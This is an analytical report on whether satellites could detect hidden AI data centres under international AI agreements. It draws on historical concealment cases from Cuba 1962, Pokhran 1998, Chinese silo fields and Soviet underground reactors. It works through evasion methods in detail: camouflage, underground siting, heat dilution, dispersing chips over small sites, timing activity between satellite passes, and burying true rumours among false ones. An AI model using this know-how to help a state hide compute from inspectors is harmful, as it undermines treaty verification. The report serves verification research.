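# Hiding AI Data Centres from Satellites: Camouflage, Underground Siting and Repurposed Buildings

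## What a data centre shows from above, and four ways to hide it

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Almost all the electricity it uses is released as heat. Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would cap or license the largest AI projects. Under most of these proposals, states would declare their data centres and inspectors would check what the chips inside are doing. A state could cheat by declaring most of its sites and leaving one out. A hidden facility is a computing site that a state has not declared and is trying to conceal.

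In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the enforcement of such an agreement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of chips already under inspection, steering newly made chips into inspected sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the third to fail first. Without that search, inspectors monitor only the computing that states choose to show. Strict tracking of new chips would narrow the search to chips sold before the agreement began, but owners around the world already hold millions of them.

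Satellites are one of the few ways to look for hidden data centres without the suspected state's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, class them among "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods a country can use on its own, and think infrared imaging is particularly promising. Other researchers expect less from satellites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods, such as whistleblower programmes and monitoring devices attached to the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather follow chips through their narrow supply chain than hunt for secret buildings. These researchers differ on the value of overhead detection, which means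 finding or identifying a facility from satellites or aircraft. That value depends on how many of a data centre's signatures (the outward signs by which an analyst can recognise it) a determined state can remove.

### From chips to megawatts

Nearly every signature grows with the power a site uses. Researchers measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that a site of 100,000 uses about 150 MW, of which the chips use about 70 MW and the rest of the servers and the network use the remainder. The two estimates work out to 1 kW and 1.5 kW per chip, so either is accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5.

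The ratio also depends heavily on which chips a state has. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for the largest sites, and the power needed per H100-equivalent varies almost fivefold among the examples below. The rows for China and Nebraska come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*. The last column is power divided by computing.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
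|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China (2026) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska (2026) | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (2026) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (2026) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Google Omaha (projected for 2028) | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.44 |

Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to these figures. Before cooling, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 210 MW at Horinger's ratio and about 44 MW at the ratio projected for Omaha. A project of fixed computing power therefore becomes easier to hide with each generation of chips, because it needs less power. This mainly helps states that can get the best chips. A state that has to rely on hardware like Huawei's must dispose of more than twice as much heat as the operators of the Texas site for the same computing power.

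### Construction, supply and operation

Satellites are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a sequence visible from above: cleared ground, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling equipment and substations. Even coarse images show the early stages. On 15 October 2024, the company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free ten-metre-resolution image taken the day before by the European Sentinel-2 satellites already showed the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. The following April, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. Before the roof goes on, images of the foundations can also show how many rows of computer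 racks the builders have planned.

Analysts can see construction more easily than they can tell what it is for. A May 2024 image of the Ajman site shows two fenced yards and some white storage units, but nothing that points to a data centre. Commercial archives keep old images, so an analyst who becomes suspicious of a building in its fifth year can still look at pictures from its first.

A large site also needs a way to bring in power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists substations, rows of backup diesel generators and cooling equipment as the features that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. An American substation is usually an open grey slab with transformers and steel frames on it. Chinese operators often put theirs inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables still come out of it. Power equipment also gives a rough measure of a site's size. At xAI's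 Colossus data centre in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists inferred a similar capacity for another of about the same size, and the utility's later announcement confirmed this. Aerial photographs of the site in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while the company had been offered permits for 15.

These clues are less reliable when an operator is trying to hide them. A power station can be many kilometres away, cables can run underground, and a substation beside a suspicious building may serve the factory next door. The computers are even harder to see. Wasil and colleagues suggest that satellites could spot computing equipment being moved, but this seems optimistic, since servers travel in the same kinds of lorries as other goods.

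Once a site is running, its cooling equipment reveals it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why this equipment is outdoors. A modern rack of AI chips, a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Blowing air through the room can't remove that much heat, so a liquid carries the heat from the chips to water, which takes it out of the building. Outside, the heat goes either to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or to air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with rows of fans on top. Such equipment looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

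Analysts can estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one of Google's buildings in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure. But the estimate can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI got an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin when it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

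Huawei's Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, shows how evidence accumulates at a site that outsiders cannot easily visit. Land clearing began in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI judged the first building to be running by June 2025, partly from coloured fringes around its rooftop fans. Satellites record each colour band at a slightly different moment, so only turning blades leave these fringes. In March 2026 water vapour hung over some of that building's cooling towers. Another building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May that building's fans were also turning, and cars were parked in front. Huawei was not trying to hide the campus, however, and the analysts knew where to look.

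### Three kinds of satellite image

Most of this evidence comes from visible-light pictures, which are sharp, cheap and frequent. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Planet Labs photographs much of the Earth every day with about 200 satellites, and that its competitor Vantor can return to an important spot 15 times a day with cameras that resolve an object the size of a cutting board. Pictures with half-metre pixels are enough to identify most data-centre equipment, though the small fans on a chiller require pixels finer than 30 centimetres. Visible-light cameras cannot see through cloud or roofs. Overhead detection has also been far better at confirming sites than at discovering them. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centres from visible-light images without some prior idea of the location, because many of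 the buildings look too ordinary. Epoch AI's own search supports this doubt, since it usually starts from news reports, company announcements or permits and then turns to the pictures. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%, even though most owners of the rest were presumably not trying to hide.

Thermal infrared imagery records the heat that surfaces give off, by day or night, so it can help show whether a site is operating. Until recently it was too coarse for single buildings. Thermal images from the American Landsat-8 satellite, for example, have a resolution of 100 metres. HotSat-2, a satellite owned by the British company SatVu, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and entered commercial service on 29 June 2026 (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). SatVu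 (2025) had already published an image at that resolution of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, which distinguishes working chillers and transformers from idle ones. SatVu sells such images and chose this one, so it is a demonstration rather than a test. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and the image can't show this, because heat indicates that a building uses a lot of electricity but not what the electricity is for. Coarser data can detect average warming around many data centres. A University of Cambridge study covered by Fortune (2026) found that land near more than 6,000 of them had warmed by about 2°C on average. But covering a field with roofs and asphalt also warms the surface, and an average over thousands of known sites is little help in finding an unknown one.

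Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves and builds a picture from the echoes. It works in darkness and through cloud, so a state cannot hide outdoor work by doing it in the rainy season. Analysts can also compare passes over the same place to measure small movements of the ground, including the sinking that sometimes follows tunnelling. Radar is mostly untried on data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists lists it as a subject for further research. Teague and colleagues suggest using it to follow ships that lay power cables, since it can detect a vessel whose crew has switched off its tracking transponder. Radar does not show what is under a roof or under the sea.

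### Where 150 megawatts of heat can go

Waste heat is the only signature that no choice of site or building can eliminate. Computing stores no energy, so nearly all the power that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A site with 100,000 H100s draws 150 MW and must shed nearly all of it as heat. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4.18 million joules, while warming the same volume of air by one degree takes about 1,206 joules. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 million joules.

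- **Water that warms by 10 degrees:** 150,000,000 ÷ (4,180,000 × 10) ≈ 3.6 cubic metres a second.
- **Air that warms by 10 degrees:** 150,000,000 ÷ (1,206 × 10) ≈ 12,400 cubic metres a second.
- **Evaporation:** 150,000,000 ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 61 kilograms a second, which over the 86,400 seconds of a day comes to about 5,300 cubic metres of water.

We can check the water figure against the permit for Google's Omaha building. The permit allows for a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or 9.1 cubic metres a second, which by the industry's usual conversion carries about 212 MW of heat at a temperature rise of 5.6 degrees. Scaling this to 150 MW and a rise of 10 degrees gives 3.6 cubic metres a second, the same as the earlier figure.

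Water flowing at that rate would fill an Olympic swimming pool in under twelve minutes. Air is harder to accommodate because 12,400 cubic metres a second, even moving at a brisk 5 metres a second, needs inlets with a total area of about 2,500 square metres, and outlets of the same area for the warm air. Evaporation needs the least water but consumes it, at more than two Olympic pools a day, and in cold or damp weather the vapour can form a visible plume. Letting the flowing water or air warm up more reduces the flow needed in proportion, until the chips become too hot. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of large AI data centres at 60 to 80% of capacity, so the flows would often be below these figures, but they would continue as long as the site was operating.

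An operator can pipe the heat away and release it some distance from the computers, or dilute it. Teague and colleagues calculated that a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep a 200 MW cluster on the seabed from warming the surface by more than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. They assumed that the cluster was 100 metres wide and that its heat mixed through 10 metres of water. Currents off most open coasts are faster than 0.17 metres a second, but in still water 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, depending on how deep the heat mixes. A concentrated discharge at the surface is also much easier to see. Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant, a far larger source at about 5,900 MW, as far as 100 kilometres from its outlet.

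Because the heat cannot be eliminated, the remaining option besides moving or diluting it is to disguise its source by releasing it where an analyst already expects heat. Wasil and colleagues mention placing the data centre inside a power plant, and a bitcoin mine or a smelter would serve the same purpose.

### Four ways to hide

A state can try to conceal that a site exists, or it can leave the site in plain view and conceal its purpose. Concealing the purpose requires a cover story, a false but believable use such as a warehouse or a chemical works. Satellites will already have photographed the building, so the secret lasts only until someone has a reason to doubt the story. Secrecy is separate from hardening, which means building a site to survive bombing. A hardened facility may be marked on every map, and an ordinary shed that nobody has noticed has no protection against attack. Observers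 who see a tunnel often cannot easily tell whether the builder wanted secrecy or protection, because rock provides both. An agreement on AI is concerned mainly with whether a site exists and what it is for. Hardening matters to it when a government is considering what to do about a site it has already found.

States have tried four broad methods, alone or in combination. The first, camouflage and deception, alters what the camera records through netting, paint, decoys and work timed to fall between satellite passes. Soviet and Russian military doctrine calls the combined use of these techniques *maskirovka*. Scientific American reports that both sides in Ukraine have put out inflatable and wooden tanks, and that Russia has painted the outlines of bombers onto runways. These techniques suit objects that move, or cases where an opponent has to be fooled only for days. But a data centre stays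 in one place for years, and netting over its chillers has to let the hot air through.

Putting a data centre underground hides the building but not its connections to the surface. Tunnels need entrances, the excavated rock has to go somewhere, and the 2,500 square metres of air openings worked out above would be hard to overlook on a hillside. A buried site of this size would therefore do better with water cooling and a river, lake or sea to take the heat. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state might use an old mine, generate its own power and pass off the digging as mining or civil works. They rate this as easier than putting the computers under the sea, largely because repairs would be easier. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and many faults in such clusters need a technician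 to unplug a part or clean a fibre. Staff would therefore have to come and go in shifts, which would bring vehicle traffic and increase the number of people who know about the site.

Using ordinary buildings is the easiest method for the builder of those that Teague and colleagues compare. Equipment arrives in normal shipments, employees attract no notice, and there is little unusual construction for a satellite to record. Once running, however, a site in an industrial shed may be easier to detect than one beneath a mountain or the sea. Some openly operated data centres already lack the most familiar sign, visible cooling fans. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that one such building can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips run hotter, but a state that cared more about secrecy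 than efficiency could space its racks further apart to keep using it.

Dispersion spreads the hardware over many small sites, each with a cooling plant no more conspicuous than a hospital's or a supermarket's. It depends on distributed training, in which separate data centres train one AI model together over network links. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. At that size, 100,000 H100s would fill twenty sites of about 7.5 MW each. The total heat is the same, but no single site gives off much of it. However, the state has to explain twenty grid connections and keep twenty sets of staff quiet, and data that would have stayed inside one building now travels between sites.

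## Camouflage and timing: Cuba in 1962, India in 1998 and China's silos in 2021

Camouflage is usually combined with other kinds of deception. Soviet officers learned it as one part of *maskirovka*, which Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes as deceiving an adversary about the nature, scope and timing of an operation. Besides nets, paint and decoys, the doctrine includes false documents, diplomatic denials, and keeping plans from a state's own officers so that they cannot reveal them. Hansen, writing in the CIA's journal, reconstructs from American, Russian and Cuban accounts how the Soviet Union used most of these methods to ship nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962. Much of the detail comes from Anatoli Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the operation.

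### Operation Anadyr

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided to deploy the missiles to Cuba in the spring of 1962. Only five officers of the General Staff did the early planning. A colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal so that no typist would see it, and from May to October nobody sent a message about the deployment, even in code. The operation was named Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of Russia, and many of the troops bound for the Caribbean received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. One general was still asking about the winter clothes after he reached Cuba. Missile engineers needed a more detailed lie, so their superiors told them they were going to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons.

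The ships left from eight ports, four in the north and four on the Black Sea, which made the size of the operation hard to judge from any one port. Crews boarded up military equipment on deck so that it looked like part of the ship, put metal sheets around the crated missiles and launchers to defeat infrared photography, and parked tractors and harvesters on top. Captains learned where they were going from a sealed envelope opened in the Atlantic. The ships' papers understated the cargo and often gave Guinea as the destination. The troops spent most of the 18-to-20-day voyage below decks, where temperatures reached 49°C or more, and came up for air in small groups at night.

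At Mariel, one of the three Cuban ports that received the missiles and warheads, the Soviets built a cinder-block wall around the unloading area, and the authorities evacuated homes within a mile of the waterfront. Convoys then took the missiles inland at night, covered with canvas. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador in Washington assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that there would be no surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were on the island, roughly four times the American estimate.

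Many Cubans saw the convoys. The missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes as they turned through small towns, and refugees brought the news to Florida. Soviet and Cuban intelligence responded by adding to the rumours, leaking accurate details through exile groups that the CIA did not trust. Cuban censors had also intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned the troops or missiles, and in late September they let these through to Miami. The CIA, which had already heard about weapons in caves and Mongolian soldiers, paid no attention. The account of these leaks should be treated with some caution because it rests on one former Cuban intelligence officer, but American analysts certainly dismissed true reports along with false ones. This matters for any AI agreement that relies on whistleblowers, because a state that cannot prevent rumours about a hidden facility may be able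 to hide the accurate ones among invented ones.

The deception was much weaker at the launch sites. One Soviet official claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Gribkov thought only someone with no military experience could believe this. Forests were the preferred sites under Soviet doctrine, but Cuba's were too sparse. Each SS-4, the medium-range missile that arrived first, needed a launcher on a large concrete slab, with several buildings, fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of thick cable around it. Canvas could cover these objects but couldn't hide their size. The builders put up no fences or walls, and they did not try to hide the missiles from the air until the Americans announced the discovery. Hansen blames overconfident planning and a lack of *maskirovka* specialists among the units in Cuba.

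American U-2 spy planes had been flying over Cuba since 1960. According to Defense Media Network, a flight on 5 August covered the whole island and gave analysts a baseline for comparison, and the next one photographed eight sites for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. These were defensive weapons, so they did not contradict what Soviet diplomats were saying. On 14 October a U-2 took 928 photographs in six minutes over San Cristobal, where the first SS-4 unit was setting up. With its slabs, cables, fuel trucks and long trailers, the site had a layout unlike that of a farm or an ordinary army camp, and the photographs were the first to confirm the refugees' reports. The first SS-4s had landed on 8 September, 36 days before the flight.

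Hansen thinks that analysts trained to expect deception could have uncovered the plan long before the flight. That may be too harsh on people who had to pick a few true reports out of many absurd ones. The Soviets hid the cargo for weeks while it was moving but lost the secret soon after it stopped, once an aircraft flew over the right place. AI chips are far easier to ship unnoticed than missiles. A data centre also has a roof and a plausible civilian purpose, which an SS-4 site lacked, but its cooling plant and substation usually stand in the open, as the launchers did.

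### India's tests at Pokhran

India had less to hide, because the United States already knew where its test site was. In December 1995 American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test in satellite images of Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed the pictures to Indian officials, and India suspended the work. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that this meeting taught India which signs the analysts were using. On 11 May 1998 India set off three underground explosions at Pokhran, and American officials learned of them only afterwards.

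According to Clark, crews at the range worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking place by dawn, so that satellite pictures would look much the same from day to day. They covered the shafts with netting and the cables with sand and local plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, pretending to be on their way to conferences, and wore army fatigues at the site to pass for its maintenance staff. Even senior cabinet ministers did not know about the decision to test.

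India had already finished the slowest and most conspicuous work. K. Santhanam, who directed the site preparations, said in an interview retold in FORCE's *Military Might* that India had dug the two deep shafts in 1981–82. For the smaller devices, the team used dry wells that villagers had abandoned. India therefore had to hide only the last stage of preparation, which it could do in short sessions. A state building a data centre from scratch has no such head start, although one that takes over an old mine or factory might.

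Knowing the satellites' orbits could have helped India to work during gaps in their coverage. A week after the tests, Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, used public orbital data to work out when five American satellites, three with optical and infrared cameras and two with radar, had been in view of Pokhran. From 6 to 10 May they made 13 to 15 passes a day, but these came in bunches, usually with two gaps a day of three to nearly eight hours. The explosions came at 10:14 UTC on 11 May, almost two hours after one satellite had passed and two and a half hours before the next.

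This shows that India could have worked between passes, but it is weaker evidence that India did. Gaps of three hours or more make up about half of the period in Thomson's table, so a test at a random time would have had about an even chance of falling in one. Hiding the explosions themselves from satellites would also have achieved little, because seismometers recorded them. Rao, an Indian scientist interviewed by The Week (2018), confirmed that satellite passes can be calculated, but said that the fundamental thing was to maintain secrecy and keep activity at the site to a minimum.

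A satellite did photograph the final preparations. The Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998) carries a *Time* report that pictures taken six hours before the blasts showed clear evidence of the preparations. This fits Thomson's table, which lists an optical satellite pass at 04:25 UTC, 5.8 hours before the explosions and just after midnight in Washington. The pictures went to an agency that was processing images of India on a routine schedule. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reported that none of the image analysts responsible for India were on alert that night, because earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual. India's concealment therefore only had to keep the site looking unremarkable until the last day.

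The CIA's director asked Admiral David Jeremiah to investigate. At a news conference (CIA, 1998), Jeremiah blamed a shared assumption that India's new government would not keep its election promises on nuclear weapons because testing would do India so much economic harm. One analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. After the tests, Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on it for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something had been under way. But similar activity had been going on at the range for years, so the last few days before the tests had not stood out. US intelligence had also collected more material than it read, leaving "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Jeremiah called American failure and Indian success "about equal" as explanations.

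Jeremiah accepted that showing India the evidence in 1995 had probably helped it to hide its preparations in 1998, but he thought it had also probably averted a test at the time. Inspectors under an AI agreement would face the same trade-off whenever they used an image to demand access to a suspicious building, because the state would learn from the image what to cover next time. Clark writes that India also staged missile preparations at Chandipur, on the other side of the country, to draw the satellites away. This diversion is doubtful, because Clark relies on press accounts from the same month and Jeremiah said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to the report.

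More alert analysts might have caught the 1998 preparations, but US intelligence had also missed India's 1974 test. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, compared the official inquiries into the two failures and found their explanations very similar. Both blamed the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies.

### The shelters over China's silos

Using commercial satellite images, outside researchers Lewis and Eveleth (2021) reported in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that China was building 120 silos for intercontinental missiles in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Eveleth had recognised the shelters over the holes as the kind researchers had already seen at Jilantai, a missile training area, where silo parts were lying outside. At Yumen more than a hundred shelters stood about three kilometres apart. Some older images showed a circular pit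 before the shelter went over it.

Once analysts knew the shape, they quickly found more fields. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (2021), a second field, near Hami, was announced on 26 July 2021 and a third, in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August. Work at Hami had begun only that March. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the current counts.

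| Field | Silos reported in 2021 | Silos counted in 2026 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 120 | 120 | 1,110 km² |
| Hami | 110 | 110 | 1,030 km² |
| Yulin (also called Ordos or Hanggin Banner) | at least 29 | 90 | 830 km² |

Most of the shelters were inflatable domes, like those over indoor tennis courts, with airlocks for people and vehicles. *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (Federation of American Scientists, 2021) explains that they protected the work from sandstorms and from winter temperatures below −25°C, which can freeze and crack concrete. The domes also hid from cameras how the silos were built. Radar could partly penetrate the fabric, and an image from July 2021 showed the frame of an airlock and the outlines of some structures underneath. By late 2021 builders had removed more than 40 shelters, exposing what looked like silo hatches, small auxiliary buildings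 and wide access roads for missile transporters.

The covers therefore hid the details of each silo but revealed the programme as a whole. A single dome might have been a sports hall, but analysts could identify these by their number, their spacing and their resemblance to the domes at a known missile site. The Federation of American Scientists found no other dome complexes on that scale in China, and when a similar spacing pattern appeared elsewhere, sharper images showed windmills. Less distinctive covers went unreported for longer. The first 11 shelters at Yumen were plain solid sheds built between March and October 2020, and outside analysts did not report them until summer 2021. Lewis and Eveleth at first dated the whole project to February 2021, then found the earlier work in archived images.

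The same could happen to a state that hid many data centres under one standard design of roof, fan screen or cooling shed. Once analysts had confirmed one site, perhaps with a defector's help, they would know what to look for at the others, and image-recognition software could help them search. Varying the buildings would avoid this, but each one would need its own design. Using the ordinary sheds that local builders put up would be better still.

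But China may not have been trying very hard to hide the silos. The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) judged that they were "clearly being built to be discovered". Lewis leaned towards thinking that China was digging more silos than it had missiles for, so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them, while Eveleth was neutral. The United States had once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles on this principle, and China built shallow fake silos for an older missile. Such decoys work only if they are seen, so the discovery of the fields is a poor guide to how long China could have hidden something it really wanted to keep secret. Decoy data centres would also be harder to arrange. An empty silo can look like a full one from above, but an empty data centre gives off no waste heat, and faking that heat would take about as much power as running a real one.

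Later images have shown more of the fields but have not settled how many silos hold missiles. In April and May 2024, covers reappeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, which Kristensen and colleagues connect with American intelligence reports that corruption had left some silo lids unable to open properly. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, reported more than 80 pads in the surrounding desert, along with bunkers and communications sites. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading. Either the Pentagon is wrong, it has better evidence, or commercial satellites have missed many short loading operations at some of the most closely watched places in China.

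### Waiting for the satellite to pass

Timing is harder to use now than in 1998, mainly because there are more satellites and more people can get their pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *June 1998 Intelligence News* (1998) reported a new website with the world's largest collection of images at two-metre resolution, all from an archive. Until then, a private analyst had needed weeks or months to get a picture. By 2021 Planet was photographing the Yumen area almost daily at three-metre resolution. Lewis and Eveleth say they could not have found the field without this coverage, because one high-resolution image takes in only about 80 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the site.

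The number of satellite passes is a poor guide to how much time a hider has left. Vantor can visit an important spot 15 times a day, but the five American satellites over Pokhran made almost as many passes. The hider's time depends on how evenly the visits are spaced, how many different operators the hider has to track, and whether anyone looks at the pictures. The spacing and the number of operators have both become much worse for the hider. The American failure in 1998 was in looking at the pictures, and more images do not by themselves solve that problem.

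These methods don't help a data centre's builder much. At Pokhran a crew could put a bulldozer back in its place by morning, but a data centre's foundations and steel frame stay in place between satellite passes. A large tent could cover part of the work, but it would appear in every image, and analysts could ask why a warehouse needed one.

An operating data centre could in principle pause whenever a satellite passed, because software can save the state of a training run and resume it later. On 10 May 1998 the five satellites were in view of Pokhran for a little under three hours in total, so an operator who stopped for every pass would have lost about 12% of the day. Pausing would have hidden turning fans and most of the vapour, but the cooling towers and substation would have remained, and warm equipment takes time to cool. With today's hundreds of satellites, the pauses would overlap.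 Pausing for only some of them would still create a new signature, since anyone with access to the grid's records could see a 150 MW load switching off whenever one of those satellites came over the horizon.

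## Reactors inside mountains: Krasnoyarsk-26 and China's Project 816

A builder who cannot clear the site before each satellite pass can build under rock instead. The closest precedents for a buried data centre are plutonium plants, because their reactors give off heat day and night, and far more than a data centre does. A Soviet-type plutonium production reactor holds uranium in channels through a large stack of graphite. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium for weapons, and water pumped through the channels carries away the heat. The Soviet Union put three such reactors inside a mountain in Siberia and ran them for decades. China worked on a similar plant for 17 years but abandoned it before it produced anything.

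### The plant above the Yenisei

The Soviet government ordered an underground plant, Combine No. 815, to be built on 26 February 1950, according to *MCP* (2025), a short history by Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom. The plant is on the east bank of the Yenisei, about 50 kilometres downstream from the city of Krasnoyarsk. The town built for its workers had only a postbox name, Krasnoyarsk-26, until 1994, and is now called Zheleznogorsk. The environmental group Bellona (2001) puts the reactors and the chemical plant 250 to 300 metres underground, while Atomic Archive's *C.I.S.'s Nuclear Facilities* gives 200 to 250 metres.

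According to Diakov (2011), *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, each of the three reactors was designed to produce 1,450 MW of heat. Engineers later raised this to 2,000 MW, about 13 times the heat from a 150 MW data centre. The first reactor started in August 1958 and the second in July 1961. Diakov's table dates the third to January 1961, but this is probably an error, because the text says construction continued until 1963. World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor* dates the third reactor's start to December 1963, and Rosatom dates it to 1964.

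According to Diakov, the tunnels were built to protect the reactors from an American nuclear attack. Rosatom's *Plant inside the Mountain* describes features that only make sense for this purpose, such as expansion chambers in the transport and ventilation tunnels to weaken a shockwave, with strong steel barriers behind them. The rock also helped to keep the plant secret, but most of the secrecy came from the state's control of the people and land around it.

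The same account says that the ventilation system could supply several million cubic metres of air an hour. A 150 MW data centre cooled by air alone would need about 45 million. The Soviet builders could manage with much smaller air shafts than such a data centre would need because water removed the reactors' heat.

### A city missing from the map

Krasnoyarsk-26 was one of ten closed cities that the Soviet Union built for its nuclear weapons programme. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes their security. Maps did not show them. Each had a double fence around a large restricted area, with more fences and armed guards around the plants inside it. In another zone beyond the outer fence, every resident needed a permit, and outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms. Censors read all the mail, and personal telephone calls outside the city were forbidden.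 New workers signed a promise not to reveal the names of nearby towns, rivers or lakes, since these could help someone find the city. Until 1957 most residents could leave only with permission for a particular trip.

The builders were a greater risk to secrecy than the permanent staff because the builders would eventually leave. More than 27,000 prisoners were working at Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1953. The security service avoided sending prisoners due for release within three years to nuclear sites. Prisoners who finished the work served the rest of their sentences in the remote camps at Vorkuta, and on release had to live in the far north or Central Asia. Soldiers in the construction units signed a 25-year non-disclosure agreement.

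The security service also helped each nuclear plant prepare a cover story. Bukharin does not give the one for Krasnoyarsk-26, but the work looked like mining, and foreign observers took the site for a mine for several years. According to Rosatom, the builders cut a shelf into the river bank for a railway and a road, and used rock from the tunnels to build the roads. This gave the excavated rock an ordinary use, although the shelf was a large new feature beside the river.

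A modern state could copy some of these measures, but few could copy all of them. A data centre needs far fewer workers than a plutonium plant, so it might not need a city. The ban on aircraft was one of the most effective Soviet measures. The older plutonium complex in the Urals had operated for almost 15 years before the first aircraft flew over it, the U-2 in which Gary Powers was shot down. Such a ban no longer helps much, because it doesn't stop satellites.

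### What American intelligence knew

American intelligence heard about the Krasnoyarsk site within about a year of the order to build it. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt, the CIA analyst who chose atomic targets in Siberia for U-2 flights in 1957, lists the evidence available that year. In early 1951 a defector known as Icarus reported that many trainloads of mining equipment had gone to the site from the Soviet uranium mines in East Germany. Icarus concluded that the Soviets were going to mine uranium at the site. By 1952 the interior ministry had removed every administrative centre in the district from the list it published each year. This was meant to hide the place, but anyone comparing one year's list with the next could see which district had become secret.

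A German prisoner of war who had spent several years on the construction site then reported hearing about many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels. In early 1957, in the Aleutian Islands, the Americans recovered a camera balloon that had drifted across the Soviet Union. Its photographs showed a new city with apartment houses, laboratories and workshops, next to "a vast mining enterprise". Lowenhaupt suspected that part of the installation was underground and hoped that sharper pictures would explain it. A U-2 flew there that August, but thick cloud covered the site.

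The CIA also interviewed someone who had been at the plant that year, and Burr (2018) published the report in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*. The source described eight watchtowers, an installation "entirely underground" and "tremendous heat" coming up the elevator shaft. Some people at the site were sure it was an atomic plant, though the guards were forbidden to speculate. The first reactor did not start until the following year, so the heat is weaker evidence than it seems and may have come from the steam that the builders piped into the tunnels.

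By the end of 1957, the Americans knew where the plant was, had good reason to think it was underground and had heard that it was atomic, but they could not confirm what it made. Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises an American estimate from about 1961 that identified two plutonium sites, one near Kyshtym in the Urals and the other near Tomsk. According to the estimate, there might be others, but the evidence was insufficient. By then, Krasnoyarsk's first reactor had been running for about three years.

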